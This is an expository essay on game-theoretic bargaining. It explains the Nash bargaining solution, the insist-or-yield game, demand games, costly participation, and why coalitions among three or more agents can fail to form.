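# Why Self-Interested Bargainers Compromise Instead of Ending With No Agreement

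## The bargaining problem and what counts as yielding

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. An employer and a trade union both lose from a strike, yet they want different wages. Two countries both gain from trade, yet each wants the other to cut its tariffs first. Such parties often settle, but sometimes each holds out for a better deal and they end with no deal, which all of them like less than the deal they refused. Bargaining theorists try to work out which outcome to expect from agents who care only about their own results. Their field is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

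The smallest example of a bargaining problem has two people and two possible deals. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe two people who want to meet at a concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from meeting at their favourite concert, 1 from meeting at the other one, and 0 from not meeting. Both gain from either deal, but they disagree about which is better.

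### Deals, payoffs and the fallback

The mathematician John Nash set out the standard model of bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It leaves out the details of a negotiation and represents each possible deal as a pair of payoffs, numbers that measure how much each party wants the outcome. Payoffs also account for risk, so a party likes a sure payoff of 2 exactly as much as a coin toss between 1 and 3. The two parties' payoffs have no common unit, because doubling all of one party's payoffs doesn't change what that party prefers. A payoff of 2 for each party therefore need not mean they are equally satisfied.

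The feasible set contains every payoff pair that the parties could bring about by agreeing, including by agreeing to a lottery. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple deciding between the park and the movies. They can toss a coin, and each person's payoff from the toss is the average of that person's payoffs from the two outings. Lotteries therefore add payoff pairs that lie between those of the individual deals.

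The disagreement point, or fallback, is what each party gets if they make no deal. For the two concertgoers, it is 0 each. Kıbrıs points out an asymmetry that causes much of the trouble in bargaining: a deal needs everyone's consent, but any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Meeting at the Bach concert is Pareto-optimal, but missing each other is not. A separate condition, individual rationality, requires that each party get at least its fallback. Roth (1977) notes in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that neither condition implies the other. A deal that gives everything to one side and leaves the other below its fallback can be Pareto-optimal. The disagreement point is individually rational by definition, but it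 is not Pareto-optimal if some deal would make both sides better off.

### The insist-or-yield game

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks what happens when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for only one, so one of them has to back up. The insist-or-yield game assigns payoffs to situations like this. Two agents, A and B, each have a preferred deal, and each chooses whether to insist on it or yield without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

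| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If one player insists and the other yields, they carry out the deal the first player wants, which gives that player 3 and the other 1. If both insist, there is no deal and each gets the fallback of 0. If both yield, a coin toss picks the deal, so each has an even chance of 3 or 1, an average of 2. The game differs here from the concert example, where two people who both give way go to opposite halls and miss each other.

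The payoffs are the same as in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. In Stanford's *Chicken*, a driver gets 0 if they crash, 1 for swerving alone, 2 if both swerve, and 3 for going straight while the other swerves.

The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). The Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the edge that joins the two deals. Payoffs there sum to 4, so any gain for A is a loss for B.

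### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash wanted to know how much each of two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should expect to get. He set out axioms that any answer should meet, and modern versions list four. The deal must be Pareto-optimal. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both must get the same payoff (symmetry). Changing the units of one party's payoffs must not change the deal (scale invariance). If the parties would pick a certain deal from a large set, they must still pick it after some of the other deals are removed (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

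The only rule that meets all four picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B), where u is a party's payoff from the deal and d is its payoff without a deal.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible deal can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where payoffs sum to 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto-optimality leave only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

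In the insist-or-yield game, the agents' gains multiply to 3 × 1 = 3 under either agent's preferred deal and 2 × 2 = 4 under the coin toss, so the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution. Nash wrote that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. His worked example is a barter in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values that Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The solution does not equalise gains, and since the two scales have no common unit, one cannot conclude from these figures that Bill did better.

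The last axiom is the one people dispute. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could hope for.

A result by Roth matters more for explaining why bargainers agree at all. He replaced Pareto-optimality with the requirement that each party gain something over its fallback, and the Nash solution was still the only one left. If each party need only get no less than its fallback, exactly one other rule survives, which is to disagree every time. So the axioms determine the terms of an agreement, but they assume that self-interested parties avoid a breakdown rather than explaining how they do.

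### Why equilibrium and Pareto-optimality are separate tests

To see whether the parties would reach a deal, theorists model the choices each one makes. Their basic tool, also from Nash, is the Nash equilibrium, which *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) called an equilibrium point. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both people going to the Bach concert is an equilibrium because the Stravinsky lover's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if they walked out. The definition does not cover moves that several agents make together, which become important once three or more agents can form coalitions.

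Some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, a figure from Schelling, and the seller would accept as little as $15,000 and can name one final price. The buyer announces that he will refuse anything above $16,000. If the seller believes him and asks $16,000, neither would gain by changing only his own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the seller asked $19,000, the buyer would gain $1,000 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach, including after prices the seller never actually asks. The buyer's threat fails this test because he would be better off accepting $19,000. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, use this stricter standard because a bargainer can dismiss talk of a "final offer" unless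 the other side would want to stand by it.

An outcome can be an equilibrium without being Pareto-optimal, or Pareto-optimal without being an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium if neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. It is Pareto-optimal if no feasible outcome, including those that require both agents to change strategy, would make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

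The prisoner's dilemma shows both failures. Two suspects each decide whether to confess. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, both get payoffs of 6 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 7 and the silent partner 0. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so joint confession is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer joint silence, which is Pareto-optimal. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize to Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler called this kind of result "collective irrationality" and gave trade wars as an example.

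The coin toss in the insist-or-yield game is Pareto-optimal and is the Nash bargaining solution, but like joint silence it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to insisting. An equilibrium can also fail to be Pareto-optimal, even if it is subgame-perfect. Binmore and colleagues describe bargainers who each lose the same small fixed amount for every round without a deal. Some of the subgame-perfect equilibria there include refused offers, so the parties lose part of what they are dividing before they agree.

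### Yielding and its neighbours

An agent yields when it accepts a deal worse for itself than the one it demanded, but no worse than the disagreement point. A concession is a single step in which an agent lowers its demand during bargaining. A compromise strategy is a rule for when and how far to yield.

Bargainers can yield without altruism, that is, without caring about the other party's payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if guilt makes each suspect in the prisoner's dilemma prefer joint silence to betraying a silent partner, joint silence becomes an equilibrium. But guilt changes the suspects' payoffs, so they are playing a different game. Yielding doesn't require that change. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements with opposed aims, each with an even chance of total victory. Victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average.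 If a compromise would give each side 60, both do better to take it, even if each thinks the other's aims are worthless.

The borderline case is an agent that yields to someone who is certain to insist. A selfish agent yields because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. An altruist also yields, with the other side's payoff of 3 as an extra reason, so an observer cannot tell them apart. Their behaviour can differ only when the other side is going to yield. Suppose the two payoffs share a unit, and A adds to its own payoff a fraction w of B's. If B yields, insisting is worth 3 + w to A, and yielding is worth 2 + 2w. A prefers to yield only if w is greater than 1, which means A cares more about B's payoff than about its own. Ordinary goodwill would therefore not be enough to make A accept the coin toss rather than insist.

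Capitulation means accepting less than the fallback. In Tomasik's example, a movement that settled for 40 would be capitulating, since fighting on was worth 50. A self-interested agent can have reason to yield but never to capitulate, so it matters what the fallback is, and that is sometimes unclear. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar. If they deadlock, both get nothing, but one of them could leave and accept 40 cents from someone else. For that person, 30 cents is better than deadlock but worse than the outside offer. If the offer is really open, accepting 30 cents is capitulation, because that person can get 40 cents without the other bargainer's consent.

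The 40 cents is not necessarily the disagreement point in Nash's formula. If it were, the person would get 70 cents, the 40 plus half of the remaining 60. Binmore and colleagues report a different result for equally patient bargainers who trade offers quickly. An outside offer of less than about half the dollar has no effect, because a threat to leave for 40 cents is not credible when staying brings about 50. An outside offer of 60 cents would raise the person's share only to about 60. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested both predictions in the laboratory, and the second did well against the first, which was the conventional one. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) bases the choice of disagreement point on why the parties want to settle. The disagreement point is what each gets during a deadlock if they dislike delay, or what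 each would get after talks collapse if that is what they fear.

Splitting the difference means settling halfway between the two demands, but an agent can yield by much more or much less than that. The midpoint also depends on the opening demands. If the buyer of the house offers $16,000 and the seller asks $19,000, the midpoint is $17,500, but if the seller had asked $20,000, it would have been $18,000. The midpoint also does not generally match the Nash solution. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union bargains with a candidate country over a tariff t, between 0 and 1, on the Union's goods. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, and the candidate, which is risk-averse, has a payoff of the square root of t. The midpoint is a tariff of 1/2, but the Nash solution is 1/3 because it gives a party less if that party is risk-averse. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about 0.38.

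The coin toss is a borderline case of splitting the difference. Before the toss, each agent's expected payoff is 2, halfway between 1 and 3. Afterwards, one agent has 3 and the other has 1, and they have carried out one side's preferred deal in full. Both have still yielded, since each gave up its demand for a guaranteed 3.

### What remains open

Schelling asked why a bargainer makes the final concession and answered, "Because he thinks the other will not." Each side's choice therefore depends on what it thinks the other expects. Both sides prefer any deal within a certain range to no agreement, but Schelling wrote that this range has "no resting place," because at any point in it at least one side would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other side knows it.

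Can failure to agree be an equilibrium, with each side holding out as its best reply to the other? If the parties do settle, why would a self-interested agent be the one to yield? When is a compromise strategy stable, meaning that no single agent gains by deviating from it when all the others use it? An agent with a reputation for yielding gives everyone it meets a reason to insist, so even if yielding is sensible in one encounter, an agent that always yields may do worse overall.

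## When two bargainers can end with no agreement

In the insist-or-yield game, both agents insisting is not an equilibrium, because each gets 0 and either could get 1 by yielding while the other insists. Both yielding is not an equilibrium either, since each would rather insist if the other yields. If neither agent chooses at random, the only equilibria are the two in which one agent insists and the other yields, and both of these equilibria end in a deal.

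There are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields. If nothing distinguishes the agents, neither has grounds to expect the other to yield. Game theorists treat this case with mixed strategies, in which an agent picks its action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose B insists with probability p. If A insists, it gets 3 when B yields and nothing when B insists, so its average is 3(1 − p). If A yields, it gets 2 when B yields and 1 when B insists, so its average is 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. The two averages are equal when p is 1/2. If B insists less often than that, A should always insist, and if B insists more often, A should always yield. The same calculation applies to B. So there is a third equilibrium, in which each agent insists half the time, and it is the only one in which both agents follow the same strategy.

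In this equilibrium, both agents insist in a quarter of their encounters and end with no deal. Because of these failed encounters, each averages 1.5 instead of the 2 they would average if they always tossed a coin between the two deals. Neither agent has made a mistake, since each knows all the payoffs and the other's strategy, and every strategy averages 1.5 against an opponent who insists half the time. Insisting half the time is therefore a stable strategy, even though the agents lose a quarter of what they could share.

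The failure rate depends on how much an agent gets by yielding. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen solve the same kind of game for two people who each claim either a small share of a pie, a, or the large share, 1 − a. If both claim the small share, they divide the pie equally. If both claim the large share, they fail to agree. In equilibrium each claims the large share with probability 1 − 2a, so the failure rate is (1 − 2a)². The insist-or-yield game is the case where a is 1/4, with all payoffs multiplied by four. The failure rate is 4 percent if a is 0.4 and 64 percent if a is 0.1. A person who would get only 0.1 by yielding has little to lose from a breakdown, so only a high risk of breakdown will keep that person from insisting.

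### Nash's demand game

Real bargainers can usually ask for more than two amounts. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied a game in which they can demand any amount. Two people divide a pie of size 1 by naming their demands, x and y, at the same time. If x + y is at most 1, each gets what they demanded and any remainder is wasted. If x + y is more than 1, both get the fallback of 0. The game fits situations where both bargainers can make a final, binding demand, which is often hard in practice.

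A pair of demands is an equilibrium if neither person would gain by changing only their own demand. If the demands sum to exactly 1, say 0.7 and 0.3, anyone who asked for more would push the total above 1 and get nothing, and anyone who asked for less would get less. Every exact split is therefore an equilibrium, even one that gives the whole pie to one person. Demands that sum to less than 1 are not an equilibrium, because either person could gain by claiming the remainder.

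If the demands sum to more than 1, both people get nothing. Suppose B demands 0.8 and A demands more than 0.2. A could have had 0.2 by asking for it, so A has a reason to change. A has no such reason only if B demands the whole pie, and the same holds for B. So in the only no-deal equilibrium where nobody randomises (a pure equilibrium), both people demand everything. Each gets 0, and neither could get more by changing only their own demand.

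This equilibrium depends on demands that a careful person would avoid. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case. The procedure that Schulte, in *Iterated Weak Dominance*, sets out removes every weakly dominated strategy for both players, then looks for dominated strategies in the smaller game that remains, and repeats until it finds none. In the demand game it works as follows:

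1. A demand of 0 always brings 0. A demand of 0.5 never brings less than that and sometimes brings more, so the procedure removes the demand of 0. It does not yet remove the demand for everything, which is the best reply to someone who asks for nothing.
2. Now that nobody asks for nothing, a demand for everything always leads to a breakdown. A demand of 0.5 weakly dominates it, so the procedure removes it, and the no-deal equilibrium goes with it.
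3. Every remaining demand x is the only best reply to a demand of 1 − x, so nothing dominates it and the procedure stops.

The procedure rules out asking for everything, but it doesn't determine how much to ask for, because every exact split that gives both people something remains. Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, identified conditions under which the same procedure leaves a single outcome in some bargaining games with a fixed last round.

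Bargainers can still fail to agree after the procedure is applied, because it does not eliminate mixed equilibria. In one that Connell and Rasmusen describe, each person demands a minimum share a with probability a/(1 − a), and otherwise picks a demand at random between a and 1 − a, with larger demands more likely. If the minimum is 0.3, each person asks for exactly 0.3 about 43 percent of the time and for something between 0.3 and 0.7 the rest. A demand of x succeeds with probability 0.3/x, so every demand in that range brings 0.3 on average and nobody gains by switching. The two fail to agree about a quarter of the time.

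There are many such equilibria. Connell and Rasmusen credit David Malueg with proving in 2010 that one exists for any two sets of demands that match, meaning that each demand in one person's set adds up to exactly 1 with a demand in the other's.

### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash wanted a single prediction from the demand game, and he got one by making the bargainers slightly unsure which demands can both be met. Let h(x, y) be the probability that A's demand x and B's demand y can both be met. It is 1 when the demands fit well within the pie, and it falls smoothly and quickly towards 0 as they go beyond it. A's average payoff is x × h(x, y), and B's is y × h(x, y).

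Suppose A is asking for 0.8 and B for 0.2, and that asking for another 0.01 would lower the chance of a deal by two percentage points, whoever asked. A would gain about 0.01 but lose two percent of 0.8, which is 0.016, so A does better to ask for less. B would also gain about 0.01 but lose only 0.004, so B does better to ask for more. When both ask for about 0.5, the gain and the loss are equal, so neither has a reason to change its demand.

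The argument also works when payoffs are not just shares of a pie. The pair of demands that maximises x × y × h(x, y) is an equilibrium because, with y fixed, A's demand also maximises x × h(x, y), which is A's average payoff. The same is true of B. As the uncertainty shrinks, this pair approaches the feasible deal with the largest product of payoffs, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) gives an example in which the chance of a deal falls as e^(−(t − 1)²/ε) once the total demand t exceeds 1, where ε measures the uncertainty. In equilibrium, t(t − 1) = ε. If ε is 0.01, each person demands about 0.505, and they fail to agree about one time in a hundred.

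Critics have doubted the argument since the 1950s. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but wrote, "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted in Duman and Trockel). Others complained that Nash had tailored the uncertainty to his game. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, answers that complaint with a more natural source of uncertainty. A buyer and a seller send prices to an intermediary, who makes a random error in reporting each one, and they trade if the reported bid is at least as high as the reported asking price. Suppose the object is worth $100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and errors run up to $5 either way. In the only equilibrium where they ever trade, the seller asks for about $46, the buyer bids about $54, and the trade fails about 2 percent of the time. As the errors shrink, both prices approach $50, the Nash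 solution.

Duman and Trockel instead object to the assumption that both bargainers respond to the uncertainty in the same way. They raise h to one power in A's payoff and to a different power in B's, so the same risk of failure reduces one side's payoff more. A deal with a 90 percent chance might count as 94 percent for A and 77 percent for B. With those powers, the split approaches 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B as the uncertainty vanishes. Any other split that gives both people something is the limit for some other pair of powers. Duman and Trockel conclude that the Nash solution is no more robust than its lopsided alternatives. But their result matters only if there is some reason for the two sides to weigh the same risk differently. Otherwise, the uncertainty still selects the Nash solution.

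A more basic limitation is that smoothing selects among deals but does not rule out ending without one. The proof by Binmore and colleagues covers only equilibria with some chance of agreement. Van Essen's game also has an equilibrium without trade whenever the seller asks for at least $105 and the buyer bids minus $5 or less, in effect asking to be paid to take the object. Neither can gain by relenting alone, because no error is large enough to produce a profitable trade. These bids are as extreme as demanding the whole pie, and this kind of equilibrium would disappear if the rules forbade negative bids.

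### When taking part has a cost

The equilibria so far in which the bargainers never reach a deal have all required absurd demands. *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli, 1999) presents a much more robust kind. In its model, A and B take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, with no limit on the number of rounds. At the start of each round, both decide at the same time whether to pay a cost to take part, c_A for A and c_B for B. This cost can be thought of as what each could have earned by spending the time on something else. If both pay, one proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. If either does not pay, nothing happens until the next round.

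Never agreeing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however small the costs are. Suppose both bargainers plan never to pay to take part in a round, but if they did meet, the proposer would demand the whole pie and the responder would accept any offer. Paying alone is a waste, because a round needs both of them. The plans for a meeting are not empty threats, because a proposer facing someone who accepts anything should ask for everything, and a responder who expects no further meetings loses nothing by accepting.

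This equilibrium persists even if one side decides first and the other sees that decision. The responder expects an offer of nothing, so it has no reason to pay whether it decides first or second. The outcome is therefore not only a failure to coordinate, in which each side stays away because the other does.

For some costs, never agreeing is the only equilibrium, even though a deal would more than cover the costs of both sides. Let δ_A be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to A now, and suppose the two are to agree in a round in which B proposes. A's share must be at least c_A, or A would have done better to stay away. But A has already paid by the time B makes the offer, so B has no reason to repay that cost. B needs to offer only what A could get by refusing and waiting for the next round, when A proposes. At best, A would then take everything except c_B, the least that would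 bring B to the table, and would have to pay c_A again. So B will never offer more than δ_A(1 − c_A − c_B). A deal is possible only if

δ_A(1 − c_A − c_B) ≥ c_A and δ_B(1 − c_A − c_B) ≥ c_B,

where the second condition comes from the same argument with the roles reversed. Both must hold, because the value of refusing in one side's round depends on being able to agree in the other's.

Suppose both values of δ are 0.9 and each side's cost is 0.35. Agreeing in the first round would leave 0.3 to share after costs. But a responder could get at most 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, by refusing, which is less than the 0.35 it costs to attend. So the responder stays away and they never agree. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party must spend money before the terms are fixed and the other then has no reason to take that spending into account.

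With costs of 0.1 each, both conditions hold and deals become possible. A's share of an immediate deal could be anything from 0.28 to 0.9. In other equilibria, the parties can agree after any number of rounds, and never agreeing is still an equilibrium.

Whether a deal is possible depends heavily on the rules of the negotiation. If both sides know that a certain round will be the last, they cannot reach a deal at any positive cost. The responder in the last round would get nothing, so they would not attend. The round before then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed after both have paid to decide who proposes. With costs of 0.35 each, a deal is possible again, because each side has an even chance of making the demand. But if one side's cost is more than half the pie, as with costs of 0.6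 and 0.1, they still never agree.

Anderlini and Felli show why even sensible parties may have difficulty choosing a good equilibrium when bad ones also exist. A responder pays to attend only because staying away would put the deal at risk. If the parties were certain to agree at the next opportunity whatever had happened before, the proposer would offer the responder exactly what waiting was worth, so the responder could skip the round and save the cost of attending. A deal therefore depends on the parties being willing to punish absence with a delay that hurts them both.

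Anderlini and Felli then give the parties a chance to escape such punishments. In each round there is some probability that both forget everything except the date, which represents a fresh start. If this probability is high enough, never agreeing becomes the only equilibrium at any positive costs. This is their most dramatic result but also their least secure, because it assumes that both parties forget at the same moment and by pure chance. People who reopen failed talks usually remember who did not turn up. Anderlini and Felli themselves describe the theorem as only a first step. Their result about high costs does not depend on the parties forgetting.

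### Refusals that signal toughness

Bargaining can also be wasteful when attending is free, because of what each side infers from a refusal. Dekel (1990) gives a two-round example in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*. In each round, two players say "high" or "low" at the same time. They reach agreement as soon as at least one says low. A player who says low then gets 1, and a player who says high gets 2. If both say high in both rounds, they get nothing. Second-round payoffs are multiplied by a fraction δ.

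In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 says high and player 2 says low in the first round. Player 2 expects player 1 to keep saying high, so refusing would bring player 2 at most δ, which is less than the 1 from saying low now. The outcome is also Pareto-optimal. But Dekel applies a further test called forward induction, which requires players to interpret an unexpected move as part of a plan that could have made sense.

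Suppose player 2 unexpectedly says high. If player 2 planned to say low in the next round, this would mean giving up 1 to get δ. Saying high makes sense only if player 2 plans to say it again and hopes for 2δ, which is more than 1 if δ is above 1/2. Once player 1 works this out, it is better to say low and take δ than to get nothing. So the refusal succeeds, and player 2 should not have accepted the low payoff. The same argument rules out the equilibrium in which player 1 says low.

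Forward induction does not rule out a wasteful equilibrium in which players sometimes refuse in both rounds, because no refusal is unexpected. If δ is 0.9, each player says low with probability 1/11 in the first round and, if they fail to agree, with probability 1/2 in the second. About 83 percent of pairs fail to agree in the first round, and about 21 percent never agree. Each player's average payoff is 1, no more than either could have guaranteed by saying low in the first round.

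Dekel proves a similar result for players who can propose any division. An efficient first-round deal passes the test only if each player's share is worth more than the whole pie would be a round later. For equally patient players dividing a pie of size 1, both shares must be between 0.4 and 0.6 when δ is 0.4, and no such deal passes when δ is above 1/2. More patient players therefore end up with more delay. Dekel suggests that something like this could happen when negotiators have fixed instructions and must consult the people they represent before responding to an offer.

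Dekel also shows that this result does not survive a third round. With three rounds, the outcome in which player 2 says low at once passes the test again. If player 2 refuses, they might be holding out for the second round or the third, so player 1 can no longer infer what player 2 will do next. Dekel adds that readers who find the two-round result unreasonable may have reason to question forward induction.

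### How far the result reaches

Many economists expect fully informed people who are free to bargain to exploit every possible gain. This idea comes from the Coase theorem, for which Ronald Coase explicitly assumed that bargaining has no costs. On that assumption, the game that Anderlini and Felli study has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the parties agree at once because they lose by delaying. Even so, Binmore and colleagues call it "questionable" that rational, informed bargainers must reach a Pareto-optimal outcome whenever their costs are negligible, citing the refused offers in their fixed-cost example.

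The philosopher Edward McClennen made nearly the opposite claim, that players who maximise their expected payoffs will fail to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome except in very special circumstances. Kersten and Noronha (1998) quote him in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises* and see support for his claim in experiments, including one in which only 10 percent of 90 pairs reached an efficient compromise. But such experiments mostly concern people who agree to a worse deal than they could have had, which is a different failure from making no deal.

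In the classical result, self-interested bargainers who know everything relevant can still fail to agree in equilibrium. This can happen if they must choose at the same moment without knowing who will yield, if both demand everything, or if neither will pay to attend. No agreement is the only equilibrium in special cases, such as when the costs of attending are high or there is a known last round. The other games also have equilibria in which the bargainers make a deal, and rationality alone does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

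## When no coalition forms among three or more agents

A coalition is a group of agents that agree to act together and share what they produce. Two bargainers who fail to agree have nobody else to deal with, but among three or more agents, some can form a coalition without the others, which creates new ways to lose what they could have shared. Suppose A, B and C can produce 1 together, any two of them can produce 0.8, and one alone produces nothing.

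The three agents may form no coalition and get nothing. Two of them may form a coalition that is too small, which wastes 0.2 and leaves the third with nothing. Agents can also reach an inefficient agreement, a coalition that its members will not dissolve even though everyone would be better off without it.

### Naming a coalition

In the simplest model, all the agents simultaneously name the group they want to join. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory used a three-person version, in which two players became a couple if they named each other. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, studied which coalitions would form and last among any number of players. In their game, as Abe (2019) describes it in *Stable Coalition Structures*, a group forms only if every member names exactly that group, and an agent whose group does not form is alone.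 If A and B name the group of all three agents but C names only B and C, all three end up alone.

A fixed rule determines how each coalition shares what it produces. With equal shares, each agent gets 1/3 in the full coalition, 0.4 in a pair and 0 alone.

Everyone staying alone is a Nash equilibrium of this game because no single agent can create a coalition. If each agent names only itself and A switches to naming A and B, nothing changes, because B still names only B. The other possible outcomes are also equilibria. If A and B both name A and B, and C names only itself, no agent can gain by switching alone. If all three name the full group, an agent that switched would get 0 instead of 1/3.

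The equilibrium with no coalition has the same weakness as the one in Nash's demand game where both people ask for the whole pie. An agent who names only itself always gets 0, while an agent who names the full group never gets less and sometimes gets 1/3. If nobody randomises, the equilibrium requires at least two agents to name only themselves. This is because if any agent named a pair, its partner could gain by naming the same pair, and if two agents named the full group, the third could gain by joining them.

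Agents that avoid this choice can still end up alone by chance. Suppose each agent picks one of its two possible partners at random. The chosen partner picks it back half the time, so each agent's average payoff is 0.2, and none can do better by changing only its own strategy. In two of the eight possible combinations, no two agents pick each other, because A picks B, B picks C and C picks A, or the reverse. So no coalition forms a quarter of the time, the same failure rate as in the insist-or-yield game.

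### Joint deviations

Agents who can talk to each other would not stay alone for long, because any two of them could agree to name each other. In 1959, the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, called strong equilibrium, that accounts for such agreements. In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can gain by changing their strategies together. A group can be a single agent, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

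Everyone staying alone fails this test because A and B could both go from 0 to 0.4, and the full coalition fails because they could both go from 1/3 to 0.4. Whether a pair passes depends on what counts as a gain for the group. Abe's definition requires every member to gain. If A and B are together, C would like to take B's place, but A would get 0.4 either way, so the pair is a strong equilibrium. *Games of Coalition and Network Formation* (Marini, 2009) requires only that one member gain and none lose. A and C can then deviate together, so there is no strong equilibrium.

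There may be no strong equilibrium under either definition. Marini gives the example of three identical firms that can merge. In convenient units, each earns 12 if all three merge and 9 if all stay separate. If only two merge, they earn 8 each and the outsider earns 16. Under a variant of the naming rule, agents who name the same group stay together even if another member of that group has left. One firm would then leave the full merger to earn 16 instead of 12, and one of the remaining partners would leave to earn 9 instead of 8. Once all three were separate, they would merge again to earn 12, so no arrangement lasts. Under the original rule, any departure breaks up the whole group, so a firm that left would earn 9 instead of 12, and the full merger is a strong equilibrium.

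### The empty core

Now suppose that A, B and C can divide what they produce however they like. The core is the set of divisions for which no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Any two agents must get at least 0.8 between them, or they would leave and form a pair. Adding up this requirement for the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the total must be at least half of 2.4, or 1.2. The three agents can produce only 1, so the core is empty.

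If three agents can produce 1 together and any two can produce 0.8, then whatever they agree to, some pair can do better by making a different deal. If all three agree to take 1/3 each, A and B can leave and take 0.4 each. C, who now has nothing, can offer A 0.5 and keep 0.3. B can then offer C 0.4 and keep 0.4, and so on. Bringing all three back together doesn't end the process, because however they divide 1, the two agents with the smallest shares get at most 2/3 between them, which is less than the 0.8 they could produce as a pair.

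When all agents are alike, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group produces more per head than the full coalition. Here, a pair produces 0.4 per head and the full coalition about 0.33, so the core is empty. It would be non-empty only if a pair were worth no more than 2/3.

A and B could keep the full coalition together by accepting 1/3 each. This would not be capitulation, because neither can get 0.4 without the other's consent. But if A accepts 1/3 and B does not, B can still offer C a better deal. Kraus, Shehory and Taase later tested software agents that gave up part of their potential earnings to form coalitions.

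We cannot predict what the agents will do from an empty core alone. Ray points out in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that the core shows that an efficient result need not be an equilibrium, but not what the equilibrium is. To find the equilibrium, we have to model how the agents make and answer proposals.

### Bargaining with random proposers

Okada, in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, uses a model in which each round starts with a random draw that gives every agent the same chance of becoming the proposer. The proposer suggests a coalition that includes itself and a way to divide what the coalition would produce. The other members accept or refuse in turn. If they all accept, the game ends and anyone outside the coalition gets nothing. If anyone refuses, another round starts with a new draw. The agents are patient, so they lose almost nothing by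 waiting a round.

If everyone expects the full coalition to form, waiting for another round is worth about 1/3 to each agent, so a proposer must offer the other two 1/3 each and keeps 1/3. But if it proposes a pair, it has to offer 1/3 to only one partner and keeps 0.8 − 0.33, or about 0.47. Every proposer would therefore choose a pair, which contradicts what everyone expected.

In equilibrium, A proposes a pair with B, B with C, and C with A. Each agent gets 0.8/3, or about 0.27, on average. A partner will accept that amount, so the proposer keeps about 0.53. Including the third agent would add 0.2 to the total, but the proposer would have to give that agent about 0.27.

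A leaves C out, so C gets nothing, even though all three would do better with a deal such as 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. If A offered that deal, C would refuse it because C can expect 0.27 from another round. A would then lose the advantage of being the proposer and also expect only 0.27.

Okada proved in 1996 that patient agents will agree at once on equal shares in the full coalition if and only if no smaller coalition produces more per head. With three identical agents who can produce 1 together, this holds if a pair can produce at most 2/3. If a pair can produce more than 3/4, as here, there is an equilibrium in which every proposer chooses a pair.

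This result does not depend much on who proposes. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, consider rules under which the first agent to refuse has some chance of making the next proposal. However small that chance is, patient agents are certain to form the full coalition immediately only if it produces the most per head.

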